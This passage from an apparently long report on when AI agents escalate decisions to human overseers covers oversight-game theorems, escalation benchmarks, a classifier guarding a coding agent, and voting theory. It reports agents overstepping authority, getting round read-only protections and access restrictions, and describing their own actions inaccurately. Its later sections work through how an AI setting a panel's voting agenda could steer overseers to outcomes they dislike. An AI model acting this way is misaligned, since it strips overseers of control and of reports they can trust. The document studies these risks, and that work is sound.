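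The human overseer can't override the AI when it acts without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention is infeasible or would take too many resources, so safety depends on the AI choosing to ask. In this report's terms, the AI fully controls the gate.

Their main theorem says when this is harmless. It applies to a Markov potential game, a game over many steps in which a single function, the potential Φ, tracks both players' incentives. Whenever either player changes strategy alone, the change in that player's expected value equals the change in Φ. Each player's value V then splits into Φ and a remainder U that the player can't affect:

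- V(AI) = Φ + U(AI), where U(AI) depends only on the human's strategy.
- V(human) = Φ + U(human), where U(human) depends only on the AI's strategy.

The theorem also needs the "ask-burden" assumption that the human's remainder, U(human), never falls when the AI switches from asking to playing. Suppose the AI makes this switch at one step and doesn't lose by it. U(AI) hasn't changed, because the human's strategy hasn't, so Φ can't have fallen. By assumption, U(human) hasn't fallen either. The human's value is Φ plus U(human), so she can't have lost by the switch.

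The proof is sound, but its assumptions already contain most of the result. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the result then follows by definition. They also offer a version with different rewards, in which an overseer who intervenes can only shut the system down. That version requires the proposed action to be worth at least as much to the overseer as to the AI.

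The second theorem gives the AI and the human a shared reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for each question and for each time the human oversees. Designers specify which actions are unsafe in each situation. If the two players have any way to avoid unsafe actions entirely, some safe pair of strategies has the lowest oversight penalties of any safe pair, and neither player can reduce them alone without making the pair unsafe. A large enough penalty for unsafe actions can also make the best strategies safe, provided that every unsafe strategy has at least some minimum chance of a violation.

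This is a reasonable way to limit demands on human attention, but it means that the list of unsafe actions largely determines which questions reach the overseer. If nobody lists "raising one project's share above 60 percent" as unsafe, asking about it lowers the agent's reward and avoids no penalty, so the agent does best by never asking. The overseer would then not hear about a decision she cared about, even though the agent was following its reward perfectly.

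### What the experiments tested

Overman and Bayati first tried the game in a small grid world. They trained an agent to reach a goal along efficient paths, then put lava across those paths in three places. The simulated human could recognise immediate danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so she corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15 percent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and both players ended up intervening on 28.2 percent of steps.

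Overman and Bayati's larger test used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of AI assistants that use tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user hosting a party asks the assistant to give guests access to a smart lock, and the assistant has to decide whether to check the guest list and how long the access should last. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a chart of about ten steps, typically including two risky ones. Overman and Bayati then trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one as the AI and one as the human, and tested them on 30 scenarios they had held back.

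Across ten training runs, the AI asked at 99.4 percent of risky steps and the simulated human oversaw at 99.8 percent. At safe steps, the AI asked 3.9 percent of the time and the human oversaw 2.7 percent of the time. The scenario descriptions did not label the risky steps, so the models had to recognise them from the situation.

These results show that two models can learn to coordinate on when to ask, given a suitable reward. But the training reward penalised failures at steps the scenario designers had marked as risky, so the designers had already decided which questions mattered. A language model also played the human, and it received the same reward as the AI. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work. The evidence on how well agents choose what to escalate without this training is less encouraging.

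### A well-meaning robot that doesn't ask

Even an AI that shares the overseer's aims may have no reason to ask if it expects her to ignore the question. Tong (2026) shows how this can happen in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, which builds on the Oversight Game. In Tong's model, both players have the same reward, but only the human knows how much she values each result, and only the AI knows whether its proposed action is dangerous.

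In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the load is likely to fall. The operator on the floor can't see this. She values the possible results as follows:

| Result | Value to the operator | Chance if the shelf is damaged | Chance if the shelf is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
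| Item drops | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |
| 30 percent faster, no incident | +500 | 0% | 80% |

The retrieval has an expected value of −840 if the shelf is damaged and +430 if it is sound. Before hearing from the robot, the operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance of damage, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let it go ahead. Tong assumes that a question from the robot wouldn't change the operator's estimate, perhaps because the operator doesn't know that the robot asks only when something is wrong.

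Asking costs 100 in this example, and the robot expects her to approve the retrieval anyway, so it concludes that asking would gain nothing. It goes ahead without asking, with an expected loss of 840. If she had initially put the probability of damage above about 34 percent, she would have stopped the retrieval when asked, and the robot would have had a reason to ask.

The two of them could avoid the problem by agreeing that the robot will ask only when the shelf is damaged. She would then know from a question that the retrieval is worth −840, and she would stop it. The robot thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that she minds toppled stacks this much. Even so, the agreement is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average compared with never asking. It remains worthwhile as long as the robot thinks there is more than about a 12 percent chance that she minds. Her initial estimate of the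 danger no longer affects whether the robot should ask, because she learns about the danger from the question itself.

The agreement breaks down if the robot also asks about shelves that are sound. Her estimate would then stay at 30 percent after a question, and she would go back to approving everything. Tong therefore suggests keeping questions rare so that they carry information. This is a problem for any rule that protects overseers by making an AI ask more often, since overseers may learn from frequent questions that a question means little.

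Without an agreement, the operator can still learn from experience. Each retrieval from a damaged shelf has a 90 percent chance of toppling the stack or dropping the item, and neither ever happens with a sound shelf, so she would probably find out after one accident. Tong also considers a robot that asks, even though she will approve this time, to change her mind for the next round. This can be worthwhile over repeated rounds, but the first dangerous retrieval still goes ahead.

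The warehouse robot is more constrained than most agents. It can only carry out the proposal or ask about it, so it can't leave the item on the shelf or tell the operator about the bracket. A robot that could decline would probably avoid the accident, although the operator might never learn that the shelf needed repair. A robot that could explain the danger would solve the problem more directly, provided she believed it. Tong's result is therefore most relevant to systems that send requests for approval without explanation, especially when the recipient gets many of them.

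### When the AI wants something else

These models of asking mostly assume that the AI and the overseer want the same thing. That assumption matters in the original laboratory case, where the overseer prefers 50 and the AI prefers 80. Suppose the AI proposes 80 and she would change it to 50 if she oversaw it. In the Oversight Game, the outcome is then 50 only if the AI chooses "ask" and she chooses "oversee", while the other three combinations produce 80.

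If the human overseer has chosen to oversee, the AI loses 30 points by switching from "play" to "ask". If the AI has chosen to ask, the overseer gains 30 points by switching from "trust" to "oversee". Both switches lead from 80 to the same result, so a potential function would have to both fall and rise by 30 between the same two values. No such function exists, so the first theorem doesn't apply. The AI plays, the share becomes 80, and the overseer loses 30 points.

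Overman and Bayati do allow for small disagreements. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ at each step, a switch from asking to playing that benefits the AI can reduce the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. This limit grows quickly as later steps get more weight, reaching 400κ at γ = 0.99. If the shared reward is between 0 and 1 at each step, its weighted total at that γ can't exceed 100, so private differences of 0.25 allow a loss as large as that maximum. Actual losses may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

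The rule against overrides is more pessimistic, but often realistic. An overseer can't stop a shelf from falling after the robot has pulled it, or recover a dataset that the AI has permanently deleted. But she can usually change a budget share the next morning if she finds out about it. In the warehouse, the power to override would make little difference because the operator expects the retrieval to go well and so has no reason to intervene.

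An override wouldn't give the laboratory's AI a reason to ask either. If it sets the share at 80 and she catches it, she restores 50, the same result as if it had asked. If she checks only half of its decisions, it ends up 15 points from its ideal on average when it acts alone, compared with 30 when it asks. Asking becomes the better choice only if the AI loses something beyond the correction when it is caught, such as its authority to set later shares without approval.

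## How well do current AI agents judge what to escalate?

To ask at the right moments, even an AI that shares the overseer's aims must recognise when it lacks information or permission. Several studies from 2026 measure how often current agents do this, mostly in programming, where people use agents most.

### Missing information

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of necessary information in each task. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask questions of another language model playing a human, which supplies the missing fact if the question concerns one of the gaps and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

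An agent can fail by asking too little or too much, and the table shows how often each happens for models current in early 2026.

| Model | Gaps never asked about, database tasks | Irrelevant questions, database tasks | Gaps never asked about, software tasks | Irrelevant questions, software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
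| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 percent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the information. When it had to ask for missing information, it solved 39.3 percent, the best result of any model. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0 to 5.3 percent. On the software tasks, every model solved less than 10 percent when it had to ask.

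These numbers overstate the problem in everyday work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solve without asking. The rates of irrelevant questions may also be too high, since a sensible question about anything other than a planted gap counts as irrelevant.

Most of the gaps became apparent only after the work had begun. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 raised questions about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it could just read the task. This is a further reason not to rely only on checkpoints written in advance.

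### Missing permission

The laboratory's overseer may worry more about an AI that knows how to do something but lacks the authority to do it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could delete. The agent makes suggestions but also deletes some emails itself.

The study's 286 tasks are based on 44 real cases of this kind. The agent could always finish the task without exceeding its authority, and it could contact a simulated user who answered questions and refused anything outside the assignment. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, depending on the model, its reasoning effort and the software around it.

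Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1 percent of the time) as at low effort (19.3 percent). The stakes also made little difference in matched tasks, where agents overstepped 17.9 percent of the time when the action would do direct harm and 20.8 percent when it wouldn't. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent will ask mainly about dangerous actions.

Agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 percent of the other runs. Asking probably prevented some violations, since the simulated user refused improper requests. But agents may also ask more often in tasks where they would have behaved well anyway.

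Whether an agent stays within its limits seems to depend more on how clearly the user states them than on reasoning effort. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies harmless requests, such as tidying up, that leave the agent to infer what it may touch. A review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), summarises the results from about 7,500 runs. Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0 to 17.1 percent when the researchers removed an explicit statement of what it was authorised to do.

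Lim and Neo (2026) designed a more natural test in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, because models sometimes recognise an artificial one and change their behaviour. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a language model play the user from that point on. They tried three situations with each of three models, for 900 tests in total.

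In one situation, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. GPT-5.6 Terra edited files anyway in 6 percent of sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 percent and Kimi K3 in 31 percent. Some of these edits were trivial. A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three, all involving changes to comments or documents that didn't affect how the program ran.

In another situation, the agent needed to change a file that turned out to be read-only. The three models tried to get round the protection in 87 to 94 percent of sessions. An agent could reasonably mistake the read-only setting for a technical fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to get round the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 sessions.

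### How often Claude Code asks in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 real-world sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked questions in 16.4 percent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) and users interrupted in 7.1 percent.

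Experienced users interrupted Claude more often than new users did, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent, but they were also more likely to let it work without approving each action.

Claude's most common reason for stopping, at 35 percent of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed, so Claude often chose both the question and the options. It stopped to request credentials or access 12 percent of the time, and to get approval or confirmation before acting 11 percent of the time.

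These figures suggest that Claude Code has some sense of when it is uncertain, but they don't show whether it asked the right questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The company also used Claude to classify the sessions. More importantly, the data can't show how often Claude failed to ask when it should have, and failing to ask was the larger problem for most models in HiL-Bench.

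### When a second model decides

A developer can also give the decision to a model other than the agent. Claude Code originally asked users by default to approve each command or file change, and users approved nearly all of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which another model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions before they happen and allows or blocks them.

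Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can always read and search files, and edit files inside the user's project, where the user can review and reverse the changes. The classifier handles most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the results of earlier actions because they could contain hostile instructions. In testing, including both made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. But without them, the classifier sometimes can't determine where Claude got a detail, such as the name of a job Claude is trying to cancel.

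The classifier works in two stages. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
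| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removed most of the needless blocks but let more unauthorised actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might have asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history.

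When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the refusal first and looks for a safer approach. The system stops and escalates to the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier therefore works mainly as a veto on the agent, and the user may never hear about an action it blocked.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands planted in a study of 1,053 paid testers, while the testers caught 13.6 percent. On a separate set of synthetic attacks made with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic improved it.

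These are the company's own figures, and the result depends heavily on which actions the test includes. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations. Auto mode missed 81 percent of risky actions, and many of the missed actions were file edits that never reached the classifier.

### Agents that went ahead anyway

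Anthropic has also described incidents from its own work in which Claude deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live database. It attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning Claude took initiative in ways the user hadn't intended.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, then posted the result publicly. OpenAI's earlier models had given up on that step, and they generally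 stopped and returned to the user when they met such restrictions.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them and alert the user. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the following weeks. When OpenAI replayed earlier sessions, the monitor still missed some less serious violations.

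A similar problem stopped a public release two months later. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and described its own actions inaccurately. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Inaccurate reports make the failure to ask permission worse, because an overseer who wasn't asked beforehand might not find out afterwards either.

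The model had also improved in that it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

It is hard to generalise about the earlier GPT-6 Astra because two sets of tests ranked it differently against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 percent of those runs, compared with 6.3 percent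 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

### Why an agent might not ask

An agent may fail to escalate a decision for at least three reasons. It may be poorly calibrated and overestimate its knowledge or authority. Its training may have penalised asking, or rewarded finishing so strongly that asking rarely led to a higher reward. Or it may act without asking because it expects the overseer to refuse.

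There is good evidence that current agents are poorly calibrated about what to escalate. Trinh and colleagues examined more than 3,600 failed runs and found that the GPT models typically acted on a false belief without noticing any gap in what they knew. Giving these models the option to ask hardly changed how they failed. OpenAI found a related weakness in its long-running model, which got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on. Training the model to remember them helped it stay within its limits.

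Poor calibration can't explain every failure to escalate, though. In 45 percent of one category of its failures in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 explicitly acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. In one session, Kimi K3 acknowledged the rule against editing read-only files and then looked for ways around it. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but still took it, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

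Training is a plausible cause of these cases. Ordinary coding benchmarks give an agent the same score for a lucky guess as for an answer it checked with someone. Lim and Neo note that Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, has speculated that training on long tasks made the model too proactive.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a different reward. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received up to one more point at the end, depending on the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked about more of the gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

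This experiment shows that training can change how an agent asks, but it doesn't show that earlier training caused the problem. A better test would compare one model before and after training that rewards persistence. GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor come close to this, but they may differ in other ways. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* also reports that OpenAI was still planning to look for the cause.

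The evidence that agents are trying to avoid refusal is much weaker. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule might be avoiding a "no", but it might also be continuing its task without considering what the user would say. In one of OpenAI's cases, the model told the user that it was working around a security check, which would be odd if it was trying to avoid an objection. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports fit avoidance better, but they could also come from careless summarizing.

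An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only how likely the overseer is to refuse. Suppose the laboratory's AI learns that its overseer refuses most requests for shares above 60 percent. If the AI shares her aims, it should be less willing to set such a share alone, because her refusals suggest that its judgement is wrong. If it aims for 80 percent regardless of her view, it has more reason to act without asking. A simple penalty for each question would discourage asking to the same degree, whatever answer the AI expected.

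The benchmarks above don't make this comparison. The simulated human in HiL-Bench never refuses permission, and the simulated user in the test by Zhang and colleagues follows the same policy throughout. Even a positive result wouldn't show what caused the avoidance, since an agent trained only to finish tasks could learn that refusals make them harder to finish.

### Selecting mammograms for a second look

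Software with no stake in the answer can also decide how much human attention a case receives. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women to this standard procedure or to one in which software first gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, so the trial can't separate the effect of that support from the effect of choosing which mammograms got a second reading.

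*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without it, and reports that radiologists had 44 percent less reading work with the software.

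The detection rate could have risen even if the software sent some cancers to a single reader who missed them. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12 percent less common in the group with the software. The reduction wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was designed to test whether the new procedure was no worse than the old one, and the result is good evidence that the lighter workload didn't lead to more missed cancers.

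The task given to MASAI's software was much easier than that of the laboratory's AI. The software assessed every mammogram on the same question, and at least one radiologist looked at each of them, so it could not keep any from human review. The researchers could also discover its mistakes, because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. The laboratory's overseer may have no comparable way to discover the AI's mistakes.

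## Can the order of votes decide what a panel of overseers chooses?

A laboratory that doesn't trust one overseer to notice an AI's mistakes could appoint three and let the majority decide. But a majority's preferences can be inconsistent even when each overseer's are consistent, and whoever controls the order of the votes can sometimes exploit this. The relevant theorems concern voters in committees and legislatures, so applying them to an AI and its overseers is an inference throughout this section.

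If the panel decides only one number, the order of votes gives the AI little to exploit. Suppose three overseers want the project to get 30, 50 and 70 percent of the computing budget, and each prefers shares closer to her own figure. A share of 50 then beats any other in a majority vote, because the overseers who want 30 and 50 would vote against anything higher, and those who want 50 and 70 would vote against anything lower. The panel votes like a single overseer whose ideal point is 50, so the setter model applies as before.

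### A majority that goes round in a circle

The order of votes can decide the outcome when the options don't fall along one scale. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four policies and three voters. (Ali also worked on the leapfrogging model, with other co-authors.) In the laboratory, the policies could be four plans for the computing budget, with plan z currently in force, and the voters could be three overseers named Ann, Bea and Cara.

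| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | z | w | x | y |
| Bea | x | y | z | w |
| Cara | y | z | w | x |
| The AI | w | x | y | z |

The AI first proposes replacing z with y. Bea and Cara prefer y, so it passes. The AI then proposes x, which Ann and Bea prefer to y, and finally w, which Ann and Cara prefer to x. Three two-to-one votes have moved the panel from the AI's least favourite plan to its favourite, even though all three overseers prefer z, the plan they started with, to w.

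This is a *majority cycle*: y beats z, x beats y, w beats x, and z beats w. Each overseer has a consistent ranking, but the majorities are made up of different pairs of overseers. The AI has not lied or changed anyone's mind, so this is close to Riker's pure case of heresthetic.

The AI needs to control when the voting stops. If any overseer could propose bringing back z after the third vote, z would win three votes to none.

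### McKelvey's theorem

McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that cycles like the one among the four hand-picked plans are normal when a group votes on two or more issues at once. In his model, each issue is one dimension of a space of possible outcomes. Each voter has an ideal point in that space and prefers outcomes closer to it. Unless some outcome can survive a majority vote against every other, a chain of majority votes can lead from any outcome to any other.

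Such an unbeatable outcome, called a majority-rule equilibrium, is rare. With three overseers who have different ideal points on two issues, it exists only if the three points lie exactly on a straight line.

The result doesn't depend on measuring preferences by distance. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved a similar theorem for any continuous preferences, provided that no two people's preferences coincide locally. The chain can end at an outcome that everyone likes less than some available alternative. Norman Schofield extended the theory in 1978 to preferences that vary smoothly, and studied when voters could be led along a continuous path instead of through separate jumps. These results are known as the chaos theorems.

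For example, suppose the panel decides both the project's share of the budget and the percentage of its runs that a person must check. Ann would like a share of 30 and checks on 30 percent of runs. Bea would like 70 and 30, and Cara would like 30 and 70. The current plan is 45 and 40, while the AI wants a share of 80 with no checks. Each overseer votes for whichever plan is closer to her ideal point:

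| Vote | Share, checks | Distance from Ann's ideal | Distance from Bea's ideal | Distance from Cara's ideal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45, 40 | 18.0 | 26.9 | 33.5 | |
| 1 | 35, 45 | 15.8 | 38.1 | 25.5 | Ann, Cara |
| 2 | 35, 20 | 11.2 | 36.4 | 50.2 | Ann, Bea |
| 3 | 78, 65 | 59.4 | 35.9 | 48.3 | Bea, Cara |
| 4 | 80, 0 | 58.3 | 31.6 | 86.0 | Ann, Bea |

The AI gets exactly the plan it wants after four votes, and all three overseers end up further from their ideal points than when they started. Ann gets a plan very close to her ideal in the second vote but loses it in the third. In the fourth, she can only choose between two plans she dislikes.

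*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out several assumptions that this depends on. The agenda setter must know what every voter wants. Voters must act on even the smallest difference between two options and judge each vote on its own. There must be no limit on the number of votes or on how much one proposal can differ from the last.

Some of these assumptions are demanding. In the third vote, Bea moves only half a point closer to her ideal, and the AI's chain of votes fails if she thinks that isn't worth a change. But an AI might have learned the overseers' preferences from their past decisions, and software can search for a suitable chain very quickly.

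### Overseers who look ahead

Ann, Bea and Cara were myopic in both examples. Sophisticated voters, who look ahead, are better protected if the AI has to fix its agenda in advance.

In the four-plan example, if the AI announces that it will propose y, then x, then w, the overseers can work backwards. In the final vote, w would beat x but lose to y or z, so approving x in the second vote means ending up with w. The panel will therefore reject x whether y or z is in force, because a majority prefers y to w and everyone prefers z to w. It will then reject w for the same reason. This makes the first vote a choice between y and z, which y wins. The AI gets only its third choice, whereas the same agenda gave it its favourite plan when the overseers were myopic.

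The AI can do better by announcing x first and y second. If the panel approves x, x will survive the vote against y, but if the panel rejects x, y will defeat z. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and y, and x wins because Ann and Bea support it. Ann would rather keep z, but she expects that rejecting x would leave her with y, the plan she likes least.

No fixed agenda can get the AI w, because z *covers* w. One option covers another if a majority prefers the first to the second and every option that beats the first also beats the second. Here z beats w, and y, the only plan that beats z, also beats w. But z doesn't cover x, since y beats z and loses to x. Shepsle and Weingast proved in 1984 that, with a fixed agenda and sophisticated voters, the setter can obtain only outcomes that the status quo doesn't cover. In their 1981 conference paper, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated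 Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, they concluded that we can infer little about a group's decision from the majority's preferences unless we also know how the group constructs its agenda.

The *uncovered set* contains the options that no other option covers. Its members are the plausible results of many kinds of strategic voting. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) showed that some of them may be impossible to reach under the procedure described here. The panel avoids the worst result but still ends up with x, although two of its three members prefer z.

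### An AI that adapts each proposal

An AI agent would usually see how the panel voted before deciding what to ask next, rather than announce all its requests in advance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues call this *real-time agenda control*. It gives the agenda setter more flexibility but makes some threats less credible, because the setter can't commit to a later proposal that it would no longer want to make.

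Suppose that everyone knows how many votes remain and expects the AI to do what is best for itself each time. With one vote left, the AI will propose its favourite among the plans that a majority prefers to the current one. Working backwards from there gives these final results:

| Plan in force | One vote left | Two votes left | Three votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
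| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With three votes left and z in force, the AI proposes y. If the panel approves, y will be in force with two votes left, and the result will be w. If the panel refuses, z will stay in force with two votes left, and the result will be x. Ann and Cara prefer w to x, so they vote for y.

The AI therefore makes the same proposals that worked on the myopic panel, and they all pass again, but for different reasons. Ann votes to replace her favorite plan with her least favorite because she expects to end up with w instead of x. Bea prefers y to z but votes against y because she would rather end up with x. Ann and Cara form the majority in all three votes, even though both would have been happier with z.

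They can't protect z by agreeing to refuse everything, because in the last vote the AI would propose y, Cara's favourite plan, and she and Bea would approve it. Ann would then get her worst result. If Cara could commit in advance to refusing y, she and Ann could keep z and do better than they would under w. Ali and colleagues leave open how much such voting blocs would weaken the setter.

The main theorem depends on whether a decision is *manipulable*, meaning that for every outcome except the setter's favourite, there is another outcome that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer to it. The four-plan example meets this condition because both the AI and a majority prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x.

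When everyone has strict preferences over a finite number of options, the setter can always get its favourite if the decision is manipulable and there are enough votes. One fewer than the number of options is always enough, so four plans need at most three votes. If the decision isn't manipulable, there is at least one starting point from which the setter can't get its favourite, no matter how many votes it holds. Ali and colleagues prove similar results for continuous choices such as budgets, where the setter can get as close as it likes to its favourite. To do so, they either add an assumption about how voters resolve ties or treat the budget as a very large number of separate options.

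Suppose instead that a majority preferred x to each of the other plans. Once x was in force, the AI could never get the panel to approve w. Starting from z, it would get x no matter how many votes it could call.

An AI bound to a fixed agenda might do better in this situation than one that can adapt its agenda. Suppose a majority also prefers w to y, and y to z. The AI could announce w for the first vote and y for the second. The panel would approve w because refusing it would lead to y, and x would never come to a vote. If the AI could change its agenda, the panel would have no reason to believe this threat, since after a refusal the AI would prefer to propose x. Making an AI stick to a fixed agenda is therefore not always safer for the overseers.

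### Three issues, side benefits and deadlines

If the only issue is the project's share of the budget, the AI can't manipulate the decision to improve on any share between the median overseer's ideal and the AI's own, just as in the setter model.

With two issues and preferences based on distance, a decision is never manipulable if the AI's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the overseers' ideal points. The AI's ideal point was outside that area in the earlier example, where it wanted a share of 80 and no checks. It could get this outcome from myopic overseers, but it couldn't count on it if they looked ahead.

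With three or more issues, the decision is manipulable for almost any arrangement of ideal points. The exceptions occur when the ideal points of four participants, counting the setter, lie in a single plane. Ali and colleagues prove that the result holds even if the voters nearly agree with each other and the setter wants something very different.

An AI could therefore gain from adding a third issue, such as how long the laboratory keeps the project's logs, even if the current policy on logs already suits it. But adding the issue helps only if the participants disagree about it. If the AI and all three overseers agreed on how long to keep the logs, their ideal points would still lie in one plane.

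Side benefits can have the same effect as extra issues. Suppose the panel is dividing 100 hours of computing time. Each overseer has her own project, which currently gets 30 hours, and the AI's preferred project gets the other 10. Each overseer wants as many hours as possible for her own project.

| Vote | Ann's project | Bea's project | Cara's project | The AI's preferred project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
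| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 31 | 31 | 38 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 32 | 67 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 97 |

In each vote, the AI takes all the hours from one project and gives an extra hour to each of the other two. Overseers who consider only the current vote would approve, since two of them gain every time. But overseers who look ahead can reach the same result. If the panel refuses the first proposal, the AI can still use the two remaining votes to take hours away, which could leave Ann with 1 hour, Bea with 0 and Cara with 32. Ann and Bea would each end up with one hour more by approving, so Ann votes to cut her own project from 30 hours to nothing.

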